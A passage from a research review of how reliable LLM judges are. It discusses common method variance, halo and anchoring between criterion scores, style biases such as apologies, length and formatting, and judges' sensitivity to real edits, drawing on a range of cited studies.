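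There is an exception when a few models do badly on everything and the rest are at the ceiling. The correlation then depends mostly on the gap between the two groups and can be very high.

### How large is common method variance?

Common method variance is psychologists' term for the variance that measures share because of how they were collected. Psychologists have argued about its size for decades, mostly about questionnaires in which employees rate both their working conditions and their own attitudes. *Common Method Biases in Behavioral Research* (Podsakoff, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2003) lists many possible causes, including raters' wish to appear consistent, their beliefs about which qualities go together, and the format, wording and order of the questions. LLM judges probably have counterparts to some of these, such as the halo effect.

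Their review uses a more general version of the formula, in which the two measures may share only part of their method. It applies estimates from 70 multitrait-multimethod studies, in which the method accounted for about 41% of the variance in measures of attitudes and the attitude itself for about 30%. On those figures, the measurement process would exaggerate weak relationships and understate strong ones, with two unrelated attitudes correlating at 0.23 and two perfectly correlated ones at only 0.52.

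Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues (2024), in *Common Method Bias*, averaged seven such analyses covering many kinds of measure and attributed 41% of the variance to the construct, 24% to the method and 33% to error. With a fully shared method, these shares imply a correlation of 0.24 between unrelated constructs, or 0.37 if averaging removes the random error. They also compared published correlations, which were on average 1.6 to 2.5 times as large when one person rated both qualities as when different people did.

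Paul Spector has repeatedly questioned how much a shared method inflates correlations. *Method Variance as an Artifact in Self-Reported Affect and Perceptions at Work* (Spector, 1987) found little evidence that method variance distorted the measures it examined. *Lack of Method Variance in Self-Reported Affect and Perceptions at Work* (Williams, Cote and Buckley, 1989) reanalysed his data with a different statistical technique and attributed about 25% of the variance to method. In *Method Variance in Organizational Research* (Spector, 2006), he called the belief that a shared method automatically inflates correlations an urban legend. He accepts that measurements can be biased, but argues that the bias depends on the construct as well as the method.

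Spector's simplest argument, made in the panel discussion *What is Method Variance and How Can We Cope With It?* (Brannick, Chan and colleagues, 2010), is that if questionnaires inflated every correlation, none would be near zero, yet many studies report some that are. He concedes that particular pairs of variables may still share a bias. The argument has another weakness, because under the formula a shared method can cancel a true negative correlation and leave the observed one near zero. In the worked example, this would happen if the true correlation were −0.75.

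The sceptics' other main argument is that random error offsets the inflation. In the same discussion, Charles Lance describes a study of life satisfaction in which correlations measured by one method averaged 0.30, while the estimated true correlations averaged 0.29. Bozionelos and Simmering (2022), in *Methodological Threat or Myth?*, extend this argument to personnel research. They cite a simulation in which measures of typical reliability produced inflated correlations only when the method accounted for more than 60% of the variance, which is more than any review has found. They conclude that common method variance rarely changes a study's findings.

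This defence is much weaker for averaged scores from an LLM judge. Error can offset inflation only by reducing a true correlation, so it can't help when the constructs are unrelated. Even when they are related, the offset disappears as each score averages over more scenarios. In the worked example, a true correlation of 0.5 appears as 0.50 with one scenario per score and as 0.71 with five hundred.

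Neither side's figures transfer directly to language models, because each employee in a questionnaire study has a different answering style, whereas a single LLM judge applies the same preferences to every model. Researchers also don't agree on how to identify how much the method contributes. Critics say the high estimates rely on treating every disagreement between two raters as error, when a manager and a colleague may each see something true about the same employee. Spector's view that bias depends on the construct being measured seems right for LLM judges, since a preference for long answers could easily affect empathy scores more than safety scores.

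As a rough estimate, a shared method would have to account for 54% of the stable differences between models to produce Petrova and Burden's average correlation of 0.54 among unrelated behaviours. If it accounted for 20%, the top of the range implied by Anand's current judges, the true average correlation would be about 0.43. If it accounted for 37%, as the psychological studies imply, the true average would be about 0.27. A shared method is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, but it could plausibly explain half of it.

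## Do LLM judges keep separate criteria apart?

LLM judges often let one criterion affect another. In the clearest experiment, a false statement in a text lowered its grammar score about three-quarters as much as it lowered its score for factual agreement with the source. But the judge in that experiment is now obsolete, and a large 2026 audit of newer judges found no convincing evidence that they are worse than trained people at keeping criteria apart.

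### Halo in human raters

In 1920 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike examined ratings of employees and army officers on separate qualities such as intelligence, physique, leadership and character. The ratings correlated too strongly and too evenly for the qualities alone to explain. Thorndike attributed this pattern, now called the halo effect, to raters forming a general view of a man as good or poor and letting it influence every rating.

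In a 1981 review, William Cooper distinguished two sources of correlation between a rater's scores on different criteria. True halo arises because the qualities themselves are correlated, as height and weight are. Illusory halo is the correlation that the rater adds. Researchers who write only "halo" usually mean the illusory kind, but one rater's scores contain both.

Halo can arise even if a judge pays attention to nothing except the qualities in the rubric. Suppose safety and empathy are unrelated, and each has a variance of 1. A judge gives 75% of the weight in each score to the right quality and 25% to the average of the two:

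safety score = 0.875 × safety + 0.125 × empathy

empathy score = 0.125 × safety + 0.875 × empathy

Without any bonus for length or warmth, the correlation between the scores is 2 × 0.875 × 0.125 / (0.875² + 0.125²), or 0.28. The formula *r* = *tρ* + *m* does not cover this case exactly, because it assumes the method effect is unrelated to the true qualities.

Researchers usually look for illusory halo by comparing the correlations between a judge's scores on different criteria with the same correlations in human ratings. But people's ratings contain halo too, so a judge could match them and still mix up its criteria. Random error lowers correlations, so a judge whose scores are less noisy than people's would also show higher correlations even with the same amount of halo.

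### Damaging one quality at a time

*Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao et al., 2024) reports that GPT-3.5 confused criteria when it scored machine-written news summaries for fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency with the article. Most of the correlations between its four scores were higher than those between experts' scores for the same qualities. GPT-3.5's score for one quality sometimes agreed better with the experts' ratings of a different quality than with their ratings of the same quality.

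GPT-4 agreed with the experts more than GPT-3.5 did, with an average correlation of 0.63 against 0.52, but it seemed to confuse the four qualities even more. Agreement with people is therefore poor evidence that a judge keeps criteria apart.

Hu and colleagues ran an experiment instead of relying on correlations. They took 1,000 good texts, including summaries and paraphrases, and made 18 altered versions of each, every one meant to damage a particular quality. In one example, a friend advises a man to buy a Samsung tablet rather than an Apple one, and the altered summary reverses the advice but stays grammatical. Human annotators checked a sample to confirm which criteria each alteration should affect. When the criteria had detailed definitions, their judgments matched the intended pattern 94.4% of the time.

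The table shows how far four of the alterations lowered GPT-3.5's scores, on a five-point scale where the original texts scored close to 5.

| Alteration | Grammar | Coherence | No invented details | No contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.16 | 0.48 | 1.22 |
| Facts that conflict with the source | 2.78 | 2.91 | 3.41 | 3.68 |
| Invented details | 0.41 | 0.22 | 2.17 | 1.18 |
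| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

Conflicting facts lowered every score by nearly three points or more. Under the causal definition of validity, GPT-3.5's grammar score therefore partly measured factual accuracy. However, invented details had little effect on the grammar or coherence scores. The last row shows a different failure. Putting the sentences in the wrong order barely changed any score, even the one for coherence.

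GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at lowering the scores that should fall, but worse at keeping the others unchanged. Telling the models to use only the stated criterion helped slightly and inconsistently. The models penalised bad grammar and contradictions even when the prompt contained no criterion, so these penalties probably reflect a default standard of quality that the rubric does not replace.

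The models in this experiment scored one criterion at a time, so the confusion cannot have come from seeing other criteria or from having already written another score.

### When one score follows another

Asking a judge for several scores in one output can also cause halo, because each score becomes part of the judge's input for the next. Psychologists call the influence of an earlier number on a later judgment anchoring.

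Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4 score news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, in that order and in one output. Its coherence and consistency scores correlated at 0.979, so the second score added almost nothing to the first. Experts' ratings of the same two qualities correlated at 0.315.

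The effect of anchoring is probably smaller than this gap. The experts gave most summaries a 4 or 5 out of 5 for consistency, so a ceiling effect may have lowered the correlation in their scores. The comparison also cannot separate anchoring from the more general confusion that Hu and colleagues found, which would raise the correlation in GPT-4's scores even if it produced them separately.

In a second, more direct test, Stureborg and colleagues changed the position of coherence among the four scores and measured how well GPT-3.5's coherence scores agreed with the experts'. The rank correlation was 0.400 when coherence came first, 0.391 second, 0.359 third and 0.368 fourth. Later scores were less accurate, as anchoring would predict, but only slightly.

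A cleaner test would choose the earlier score at random. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) does this to study how a previous judge's score affects the next one. The judge sees a random number between 0 and 3.99 presented as an earlier score on a five-point scale. Because the number is unrelated to the answer, any systematic change in the new score must come from the prompt. In a separate condition, the judge reads that the answer has been revised but sees no score, which helps isolate the effect of the number. An evaluator could adapt this by showing the judge a random safety score before asking for an empathy score.

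### Five criteria for chatbot answers

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) examined criteria closer to those in a typical chatbot evaluation. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions on which a judge compares each model's answer with a baseline model's. They asked each judge for verdicts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then for an overall verdict, all in one output, and told it not to mix criteria. The judges were GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B. Averaged across the four judges, most rank correlations between criteria were above 0.93.

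Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges could not meaningfully distinguish the criteria. Illusory halo is probably part of the explanation, but other features of the study would also produce high correlations. The models ranged from OPT-125m, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. An answer from OPT-125m is likely to be wrong, incomplete and badly written, which is true halo. The prompt also links two criteria by stating that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness. Without human ratings on the five criteria, nobody can tell how much of the correlation the judges added.

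All four judges are also far behind the models that evaluators can use today, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was already dated when the study appeared. The 0.93 is therefore a poor estimate of halo in a current judge, though it shows that halo this strong is possible.

#### Does the rubric explain the overall verdict?

Feuer and colleagues also measured how well the five criterion scores predicted the overall verdict. They call this schematic adherence. It starts with a regression:

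overall = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × correctness + *b*₂ × completeness + *b*₃ × safety + *b*₄ × conciseness + *b*₅ × style + error

A second version adds the squares and products of the scores, so that style, for example, can matter more when an answer is correct. Schematic adherence is the share of variance that the better version explains. The unexplained share was 26% for GPT-4o mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 52% to 61% for QwQ-32B and 71% to 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. It was lower for QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B when they reasoned before answering.

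A judge could get a low adherence figure by following its instructions, because the prompt asks it to decide how much each criterion should count for each question. It might reasonably give most weight to correctness for a programming question and to style for a poem. A regression with one set of weights for all questions would then leave much of its behaviour unexplained.

Failed outputs make the figures worse because Feuer and colleagues recorded "no preference" whenever they could not extract a verdict. This happened for 13% to 17% of DeepSeek's verdicts in the two runs with the most unexplained variance.

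The criteria correlate highly with each other but predict the overall verdict poorly, which is odd because a single impression behind all five scores should also drive that verdict. Both findings could hold if the correlations mainly reflect large differences between models and the unexplained variance comes from noise in individual verdicts. When Feuer and colleagues converted the verdicts into ratings of whole models, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variance in the overall ratings. They take this as a sign that the conversion hides uncertainty, but averaging out noise would produce much the same result.

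#### An index of discriminant validity

A second measure, which Feuer and colleagues call psychometric validity, deals more directly with whether the criteria are distinct. One ingredient is the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, or HTMT. It compares correlations between two criteria with correlations within each of them:

HTMT = average correlation between A and B / √(average correlation within A × average correlation within B)

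Suppose a judge's correctness scores on different questions correlate at 0.50 on average, and so do its style scores. If correctness scores correlate with style scores at 0.45, HTMT is 0.45/0.50, or 0.90. That is above the usual limit of 0.85, so the judge barely distinguishes the two criteria.

The index combines HTMT with a measure of how clearly each criterion belongs to its own statistical factor, averages the result with Cronbach's alpha, and applies a penalty for missing scores. Because alpha makes up half of the average, a judge that gave identical scores on all five criteria could still get 0.5 out of 1 if its scores were consistent across questions. A moderate result therefore does not rule out complete halo.

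Safety did worst on some parts of the index, partly because GPT-3.5 Turbo gave no usable safety score in 33% of comparisons. It often marked safety as not applicable, which is sensible for an ordinary programming question. A benchmark can test whether a judge recognises safety only if the responses differ in safety.

### An audit of twelve essay judges

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested newer judges and preregistered the main analyses, fixing the hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. The twelve judges came from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen, and included Claude Opus 4.6. They scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on five competencies. Eleven also scored 1,400 English essays. Each judge read every essay three times.

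#### Differences in severity

The LLM judges differed widely in how harshly they marked. On ENEM's scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest 189 points below. Yet every judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 to 0.56 with the human scores. On the English essays, pairs of trained human raters differed in average severity by at most 1% of the scale, while the LLM judges differed by 15% to 33%.

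This spread, like other differences in severity, can make the competencies correlate only if an evaluator pools scores from several judges. The risk is greater when the rubric leaves more to the judge's discretion. Differences in severity accounted for 16.7% of the variance in the ENEM essay scores, but the choice of judge accounted for only 0.2% in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), where exam rubrics included the official answers. A rubric for empathy can't include an official answer, so the effect of judge severity on empathy scores is probably closer to its effect on the essay scores.

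Sunkavalli also reworded the rubric to see whether the same judges remained harsh. In Portuguese, the judges' severity rankings under the two wordings had a rank correlation of 0.89, which means that about 3 of the 55 pairs of judges swapped order. In English, the correlation was 0.56, with about 12 swaps. A judge's severity therefore depends partly on how the rubric is worded.

Judges also disagreed about which essays were better. Excluding differences in severity and run-to-run noise, about 19% of the variance in the ENEM scores was specific to individual judges. This is close to the top of the 7% to 20% range that Anand's results imply for current judges, although Anand compared whole systems rather than single texts.

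#### How to measure residual halo

Good writers tend to do well on several competencies, so Sunkavalli needed to remove this true halo first. The method was a many-facet Rasch model, which researchers often use to analyse human examiners. Leaving out a small term for repeat runs, the model sets the log odds of one score category over the category below it equal to

essay quality − judge severity − competency difficulty − category threshold

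The model predicts every score from these quantities. A residual is the difference between the actual and predicted scores, in standard units. Residual halo is the average correlation between a judge's residuals on different competencies.

Suppose the model predicts 120 out of 200 for an essay on each of five competencies. If a judge gives it 160 on all five, all five residuals are positive. If the judge overrates some essays on every competency and underrates others on every competency, its residuals will correlate. If it gives an essay 160 for grammar and 80 for argument, those two residuals have opposite signs, which lowers the correlation.

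The judges' competency scores correlated at 0.48 to 0.79 before this adjustment. Residual halo was much lower, at 0.15 to 0.49, with a mean of 0.26. It was 0.15 to 0.22 for the Claude judges, but Meta's inexpensive Llama 4 Maverick was also in that range.

The method estimates an essay's quality from all the raters together, so an impression that every judge shares counts as quality and does not appear in the residuals. Residual halo therefore mainly captures impressions peculiar to one judge.

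#### Two comparisons with people

Sunkavalli compared the judges with trained people twice and got opposite results.

| Comparison | LLM judges | Trained people |
|---|---|---|
| Preregistered: judges on ENEM, people on English essays | 0.15 to 0.49, mean 0.26 | 0.00 to 0.07 on one set of essays, 0.26 on another |
| Same-instrument check, first English set | 0.07 to 0.36, median 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
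| Same-instrument check, second English set | 0.27 to 0.58, median 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

In the preregistered comparison, the judges' mean halo exceeded the human raters' pooled value of 0.15 by slightly more than the required margin of 0.10. But the judges and human raters had scored different essays in different languages with different rubrics. Sunkavalli then had the judges score the English essays on the same traits as the human raters and analysed all the scores together. On each set, one of the two human raters showed at least as much halo as every judge.

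The second comparison is better because the essays and traits match, but it may favour the judges. Each estimate of essay quality came from eleven judges and two people, so it mostly reflected the judges' opinions. If a person liked an essay more than the judges did, the difference would count as that person's halo. When Sunkavalli analysed the people without the judges, each person's opinion made up about half of the estimated quality, which would hide halo instead. This probably explains why the same people had values of 0.00 to 0.26 in one analysis and 0.36 to 0.59 in the other.

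Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and discloses that the second comparison was made only after the first result was known. The most defensible conclusion is that there is no credible evidence of excess halo in these judges. This does not show that the judges keep criteria apart, because the people did not do so either.

### Scoring each criterion separately

The obvious remedy is to give the judge one criterion per request. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this isolation evaluation, and contrasts it with joint evaluation, in which the judge applies the whole rubric in one request. It defines an ideal judge as one whose verdict on a criterion stays the same whatever other criteria are in the prompt. A good judge should meet this condition, but a judge that ignored the criterion and always rated overall quality would meet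 it too.

Sunkavalli tested the remedy on 125 ENEM essays with six inexpensive judges. Asking for each competency separately reduced median residual halo from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell for five of the six judges. This part of the audit was small and exploratory, but the result fits the earlier experiments well. Separate requests remove anchoring and any influence from the other criteria in the prompt, but the same model still scores the same essay, so its general preferences can affect every score.

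When Feuer and colleagues scored correctness, conciseness and style separately, the scores changed a great deal, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. They concluded that joint scoring had not caused the problems they found.

These results can both be true because one concerns individual responses and the other concerns model averages. Suppose an impression specific to each response accounts for 31% of the variance in its scores under joint scoring and 16% under separate scoring. Averaged over 500 responses, the impression's variance is 0.31/500 or 0.16/500, both below 0.001. Separate scoring would halve the spurious correlation across responses but barely change the models' averages or ranking. If it also made the judge harsher or more lenient by a constant amount, all the scores would change but the ranking would not.

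A stable ranking can still be wrong. If a judge favours everything a fluent model writes, that model will rank highly under both procedures, so comparing them cannot reveal this kind of halo. Feuer and colleagues also did not score safety or completeness separately, so their result covers only three of the five criteria.

Jia and colleagues used joint scoring, which may account for part of their response-level correlations of 0.53 to 0.62. Petrova and Burden's judge already gave only one score per conversation, so separate requests would not reduce their average correlation of 0.54.

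### Joint and separate scoring with current judges

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared the two procedures using GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They mainly studied a cheaper kind of judge that returns probabilities instead of text, but they also had each LLM judge 5,003 text-criterion pairs both ways. The texts came from seven benchmarks with human ratings and included essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers.

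Luna's verdict differed between the two procedures in 24% of cases, DeepSeek's in 23% and Gemini's in 12%. Some of these changes were noise, because repeating identical whole-rubric requests on a sample changed 7% to 14% of verdicts. On that sample, agreement between the procedures was still 3.5 to 10.3 percentage points lower than agreement between identical runs. The other criteria in the prompt probably caused much of this difference, although the two sets of runs were eight days apart and the companies could have updated their models in between.

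The changes rarely affected accuracy. Only four of 27 comparisons between the procedures showed a clear difference, and joint scoring was more accurate in two of those and less accurate in the other two. After Rao and Callison-Burch corrected their main test for the number of comparisons, only the two gains from joint scoring remained significant. These were about six points each, for Luna and Gemini on essays by English learners.

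Accuracy here means agreement with human ratings, which can contain halo too. In HelpSteer2, one of the benchmarks, human ratings of correctness and overall helpfulness correlated at 0.94, so halo in a judge could raise its accuracy.

Something similar may have happened with the learner essays. Under joint scoring, Luna's accuracy fell from 45% to 33% for cohesion but rose from 13% to 31% for syntax and from 12% to 26% for vocabulary. Accuracy became more similar across the traits, as would happen if joint scoring drew an essay's scores towards a common level. But Luna's scores for these essays had been much too low and rose under joint scoring, which could also explain the gains in accuracy. Correlations between the trait scores under each procedure would help distinguish these explanations.

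An evaluator who wants to interpret correlations between criteria could score a sample of responses on all criteria together, then on each criterion separately, and see how far the correlations fall. This check is fairly cheap. Separate scoring required 4.9 times as many requests in this study but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, mainly because a judge has to write a verdict and an explanation for every criterion either way.

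## How do writing style and prompt wording move several scores at once?

A feature of style makes two scores correlate only if it affects both. Suppose answer length is unrelated to true safety and true empathy, but correlates at *a* with a judge's safety scores and at *b* with its empathy scores. Length then adds *ab* to the correlation between the two scores. If *a* and *b* are both 0.5, it adds 0.25, but if *a* is 0.5 and *b* is only 0.1, it adds 0.05.

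Researchers have often measured how a style feature affects one score, and there is good evidence that this effect (*a*) can be large for some judges. They have rarely measured how the same feature affects two scores (*a* and *b*).

### Apologies and safety verdicts

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) reports the largest effect of style on safety judgments. The study tested eleven judges from the Llama 3, Claude 3, GPT-4, Command R and Mistral families, all now at least two years old. Safety annotation specialists wrote 576 prompts about five kinds of harm, including misinformation and self-harm, and various models generated 2,303 pairs of answers.

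In one test, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had each judge compare an answer with a copy that differed only by an opening apology, and say which was safer or whether they tied. The right verdict was always a tie. The apologetic copy's share of wins minus the original's reached 98% for GPT-4 Turbo, 83% for GPT-4o and 67% for Claude 3 Haiku. Command R Plus was almost unaffected, and Command R preferred the answer without the apology by 49%.

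A more realistic test compared answers from two different models, with the apology added to all of one model's answers. This changed that model's win rate by more than two percentage points for nine of the eleven judges, but by no more than 15 for any of them. The effect is smaller here because the apology matters only when the judge finds the two answers nearly equal. When the answers are otherwise identical, even a very weak preference decides the verdict.

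The 15 points give a rough value for *a*. If two models are evenly matched and answer quality follows a bell curve, a rise in the win rate from 50% to 65% implies that an apology is worth about half a standard deviation of quality. If half of all answers contained an apology, *a* would be about 0.27. If this judge, the most sensitive in the study, rewarded apologies equally in its empathy scores, the correlation between safety and empathy would rise by a modest amount, about 0.07.

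Even this may overstate the effect of politeness, because the judges may have been reacting to an apparent refusal. In the published example, the added sentence says the chatbot is sorry and *cannot respond*, and a list of false claims about chemtrails follows.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried wordier versions of the answers and a closing offer of further help. In the realistic test, neither changed win rates by more than about two points.

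The judges agreed with human annotators 62% to 71% of the time, and those that agreed most were not reliably the least sensitive to apologies. If most of the safe answers in a dataset contain an apology, a judge that only detects apologies will often agree with people. A panel of three judges with opposing biases was less sensitive than most single judges, but apologies still affected its judgments.

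Newer safety judges seem less easily swayed. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that changes in framing barely affected most of its eight judges but strongly affected a few, and that the wording of the grading prompt made a large difference.

### Length and formatting in newer judges

Wu and Aji (2023) reported in *Style Over Substance* that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Many later studies treated a preference for long answers as a standard weakness of LLM judges.

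Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no sign of length bias. They had 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, compare pairs of answers from MT-Bench, and correlated the difference in length with the verdict. The correlation was below 0.011 for every judge. They caution that they used only one comparison prompt and one measure of the bias.

All 21 correlations are oddly close to zero. Longer answers are often more complete, so even a fair judge should favour them slightly. Chance alone would also typically move such a correlation by about 0.02 with 2,391 comparisons. The method of calculation may explain part of the near-zero values, for example if the effect of length cancelled out when the researchers showed each pair in both orders.

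In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five of the same judges on specially written pairs of answers and found much larger effects. In the length test, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. In the formatting test, both answers had the same content, but one used markdown (headings, bullet points and bold text) and the other plain prose. A score of 1 means the judge always chose the longer or formatted answer, −1 means it always chose the other, and 0 means it had no preference.

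| Judge | Length correlation on MT-Bench (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for padding (Soumik) | Preference for markdown (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | 0.68 |

The two studies differ in much the same way as Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's two tests. The two answers in each of Soumik's pairs have the same substance, so a slight preference can decide every verdict, whereas MT-Bench answers usually differ in quality. Soumik's figures show the direction of a judge's bias, but they are a poor guide to how much its scores would change in an ordinary evaluation.

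The preference for markdown might be reasonable if formatting made the answers easier to read. Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs, and they chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average. Four of the five model judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. This small check suggests that those four models favor formatting more than human readers do. GPT-4o, the oldest of the five, was close to the human rate, so newer judges are not always less biased.

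A general preference for longer answers does not replicate in ordinary comparisons, although some judges still reward padding. Position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second, is now small in many judges but has not disappeared. Soumik found almost none when the two answers were identical. On real pairs, Norman and colleagues found that one position won about 69% of the time with Qwen 3 8B and 62% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Soumik also tested. Identical answers are probably too easy a test, because a judge can recognise them and declare a tie.

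Formatting is the most worrying of these features for correlations between dimension scores, because a model tends to format its answers the same way in every scenario, so averaging across scenarios does not remove the effect. Position bias matters less because an evaluator can swap the order of the answers, and it does not arise when a judge scores one answer at a time.

### Do several scores move together?

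Each study of style described so far measured only one verdict: which answer was safer, whether an answer was unsafe, or which answer was better overall. So none of them shows that an apology or a bulleted list raises safety and empathy scores together.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, come closer. They took 600 research ideas from machine learning papers and had a language model rewrite each one in several styles, including a wordier version, an overconfident version and one with a grander vision, while keeping the scientific content. Judges then scored the versions on several dimensions. The researchers summarise the effect in a Style Bias Index:

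index = average of |(styled − plain) − (paraphrased − plain)|

Each term is the score for one version of an idea on one dimension, and the average covers all ideas and dimensions. The plain version's score cancels, which leaves the average absolute difference between the scores of the styled and paraphrased versions. This difference was 0.566 for judges without correction for style.

That figure is hard to interpret because random noise also produces absolute differences. If style had no effect on a judge's scores, but the scores varied at random with a standard deviation of half a point, the index would still be about 0.56.

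The absolute value also discards the direction of each change. A grander style might add half a point to both novelty and feasibility, or add half a point to novelty and subtract half a point from feasibility. The index is 0.5 in both cases, although the first would make the two scores correlate and the second would lower their correlation. The average signed change on each dimension would distinguish the two cases, and most of the noise would cancel out.

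The most direct evidence is still Hu and colleagues' experiment, in which spelling mistakes lowered the scores GPT-3.5 gave for grammar, coherence and avoiding contradictions. Formatting could plausibly have a similar effect on a current judge's safety and empathy scores, but these studies do not test that.

### A judge must also notice real changes

Even a judge that ignores style completely may not be measuring the construct. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, propose two measures:

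- Invariance (*S*) is the share of edits that leave the construct unchanged after which the judge's verdict also stays the same.
- Sensitivity (*R*) is the share of edits that change the construct after which the judge's verdict changes too.

A judge that gives every answer a 3 has an *S* of 1 and an *R* of 0, while a judge that changes its verdict after any edit has an *S* of 0 and an *R* of 1. A simple average would give both of these useless judges 0.5. Every pair of values in between is also possible, because the two measures use separate sets of edits and a judge's behaviour on one set does not limit its behaviour on the other. Chen and colleagues therefore refuse to combine the two measures.

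#### How the experiment worked

The construct in their experiment was whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Suppose the evidence supports only the claim that a method may improve predictions in one river basin. Some edits widened the claim's scope, for example to all basins. Others made it stronger, for example by saying that the method substantially and consistently improves predictions in that basin. Control edits changed only the formatting, the formality or the order of the clauses.

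One language model wrote the edits and a model from a different family checked them. Three annotators then read each pair without knowing which sentence was edited, and decided whether the second claimed more than the evidence allowed. Chen and colleagues kept an edit only if most annotators agreed that it had the intended effect, which left 246 of 288 edits to the construct and 96 of 190 control edits.

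The seven judges, mostly small or inexpensive models, came from companies including Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each gave graded scores, and the researchers chose a cutoff for each judge at which *S* was at least 0.90. This made the comparison fair, because a judge can usually gain sensitivity by giving up some invariance.

#### What the judges missed

On average, the judges correctly ignored nearly all the control edits (*S* = 0.945) but missed about two-thirds of the real changes (*R* = 0.319). Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest *R*, at 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout had the lowest, at 0.093. All seven judges noticed changes in scope more often than changes in strength, with averages of 0.383 and 0.262. They missed the removal of a hedge such as "may" most often, catching it only 21% of the time. A safety judge with the same weakness might overlook the difference between "this dose may be safe"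 and "this dose is safe".

An *R* of 0.319 still shows clear sensitivity, since the judges changed their verdicts after only 5.5% of the control edits. *R* also depends on the cutoff, and a lower requirement for *S* would have allowed a higher *R*. People had an easier task than the judges because they saw the two sentences side by side, which makes a small change more noticeable. Stronger judges might do better, and nobody knows how well results on overstated scientific claims carry over to empathy.

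Chen and colleagues say they found no earlier work that measured sensitivity this way. But Hu and colleagues had already damaged one quality at a time to see which scores fell, and *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of tests for judges, includes both edits that should reverse a verdict and edits that should not. Chen and colleagues' proof that neither measure limits the other, and their use of people to confirm the edits, are more original.

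#### Why low sensitivity raises correlations

In the earlier formula, scores for unrelated qualities correlate at *m*/(*t* + *m*) after averaging, where *m* is the method's share of the variance and *t* is the construct's share. Poor invariance to style increases *m* and poor sensitivity reduces *t*, so both raise the correlation.

Suppose style accounts for 5% of the variance in each score. If the quality being scored accounts for 40%, scores for unrelated qualities will correlate at 0.05/0.45, or 0.11. If it accounts for only 10% because the judge is much less sensitive to it, the correlation rises to 0.05/0.15, or 0.33. A judge that is barely affected by style can therefore produce a substantial spurious correlation if it is also barely affected by the qualities it is supposed to score, and tests of style bias alone would miss this.

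### What agreement with labels can prove

Evaluators usually check a judge by comparing its verdicts with the labels in a public dataset. To see how well a judge could do on this check without understanding the answers, Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors that used only surface features, such as length, punctuation, formatting, hedging words and short strings of characters. In four of the five datasets they studied, each label marks the better of two answers, so random guessing would be right half the time.

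| Dataset | Source of the labels | Labels predicted from surface features |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | Designers of the pairs | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | Designers of the pairs | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | Designers of the pairs | 54.7% |

The fifth dataset, HelpSteer2, has ratings of single answers, which surface features could hardly predict.

RewardBench tried to prevent this by requiring the better answers to be no longer than the worse ones. In the released data, the better answer was longer in only 40.3% of pairs, so a rule that always picks the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench did best because it has every answer in three styles and compares them in all combinations.

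A judge could therefore agree with 67% of the votes in MT-Bench through style alone. The judges that Norman and colleagues tested agreed with 79% to 85% of the votes, excluding ties, so they almost certainly used more than surface features. But we cannot tell from this higher agreement how much of the first 67% came from style. Chen and colleagues suggest reporting the gap between how well people reproduce the labels and how well a surface-only predictor does. If the gap is close to zero, we cannot infer anything about the judge from high agreement.

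The problem is worse when an evaluator validates several dimensions at once. If people tend to rate longer answers higher on both safety and empathy, a judge that only counted words would partly agree with them on both, and its two scores would correlate perfectly.

There are two reasons not to dismiss these datasets entirely. First, the predictors were trained on the datasets' labels, whereas a judge that has never seen those labels would not be fitted to their quirks. Predictors trained on one dataset did much worse on another in the two cases where Chen and colleagues could test this. Second, surface features can reflect real quality, since a thorough answer is often longer and better organised. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the voters in MT-Bench rewarded length or something that accompanies it.

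Evaluators who generate their own test answers should be especially careful. Chen and colleagues analysed a dataset whose labels recorded only how each text had been produced, and found that surface features predicted 99.6% of the labels. If a researcher creates "safe" answers with one prompt and "unsafe" answers with another, a judge might get nearly every label right from differences in style alone.

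### The wording of the judge's prompt

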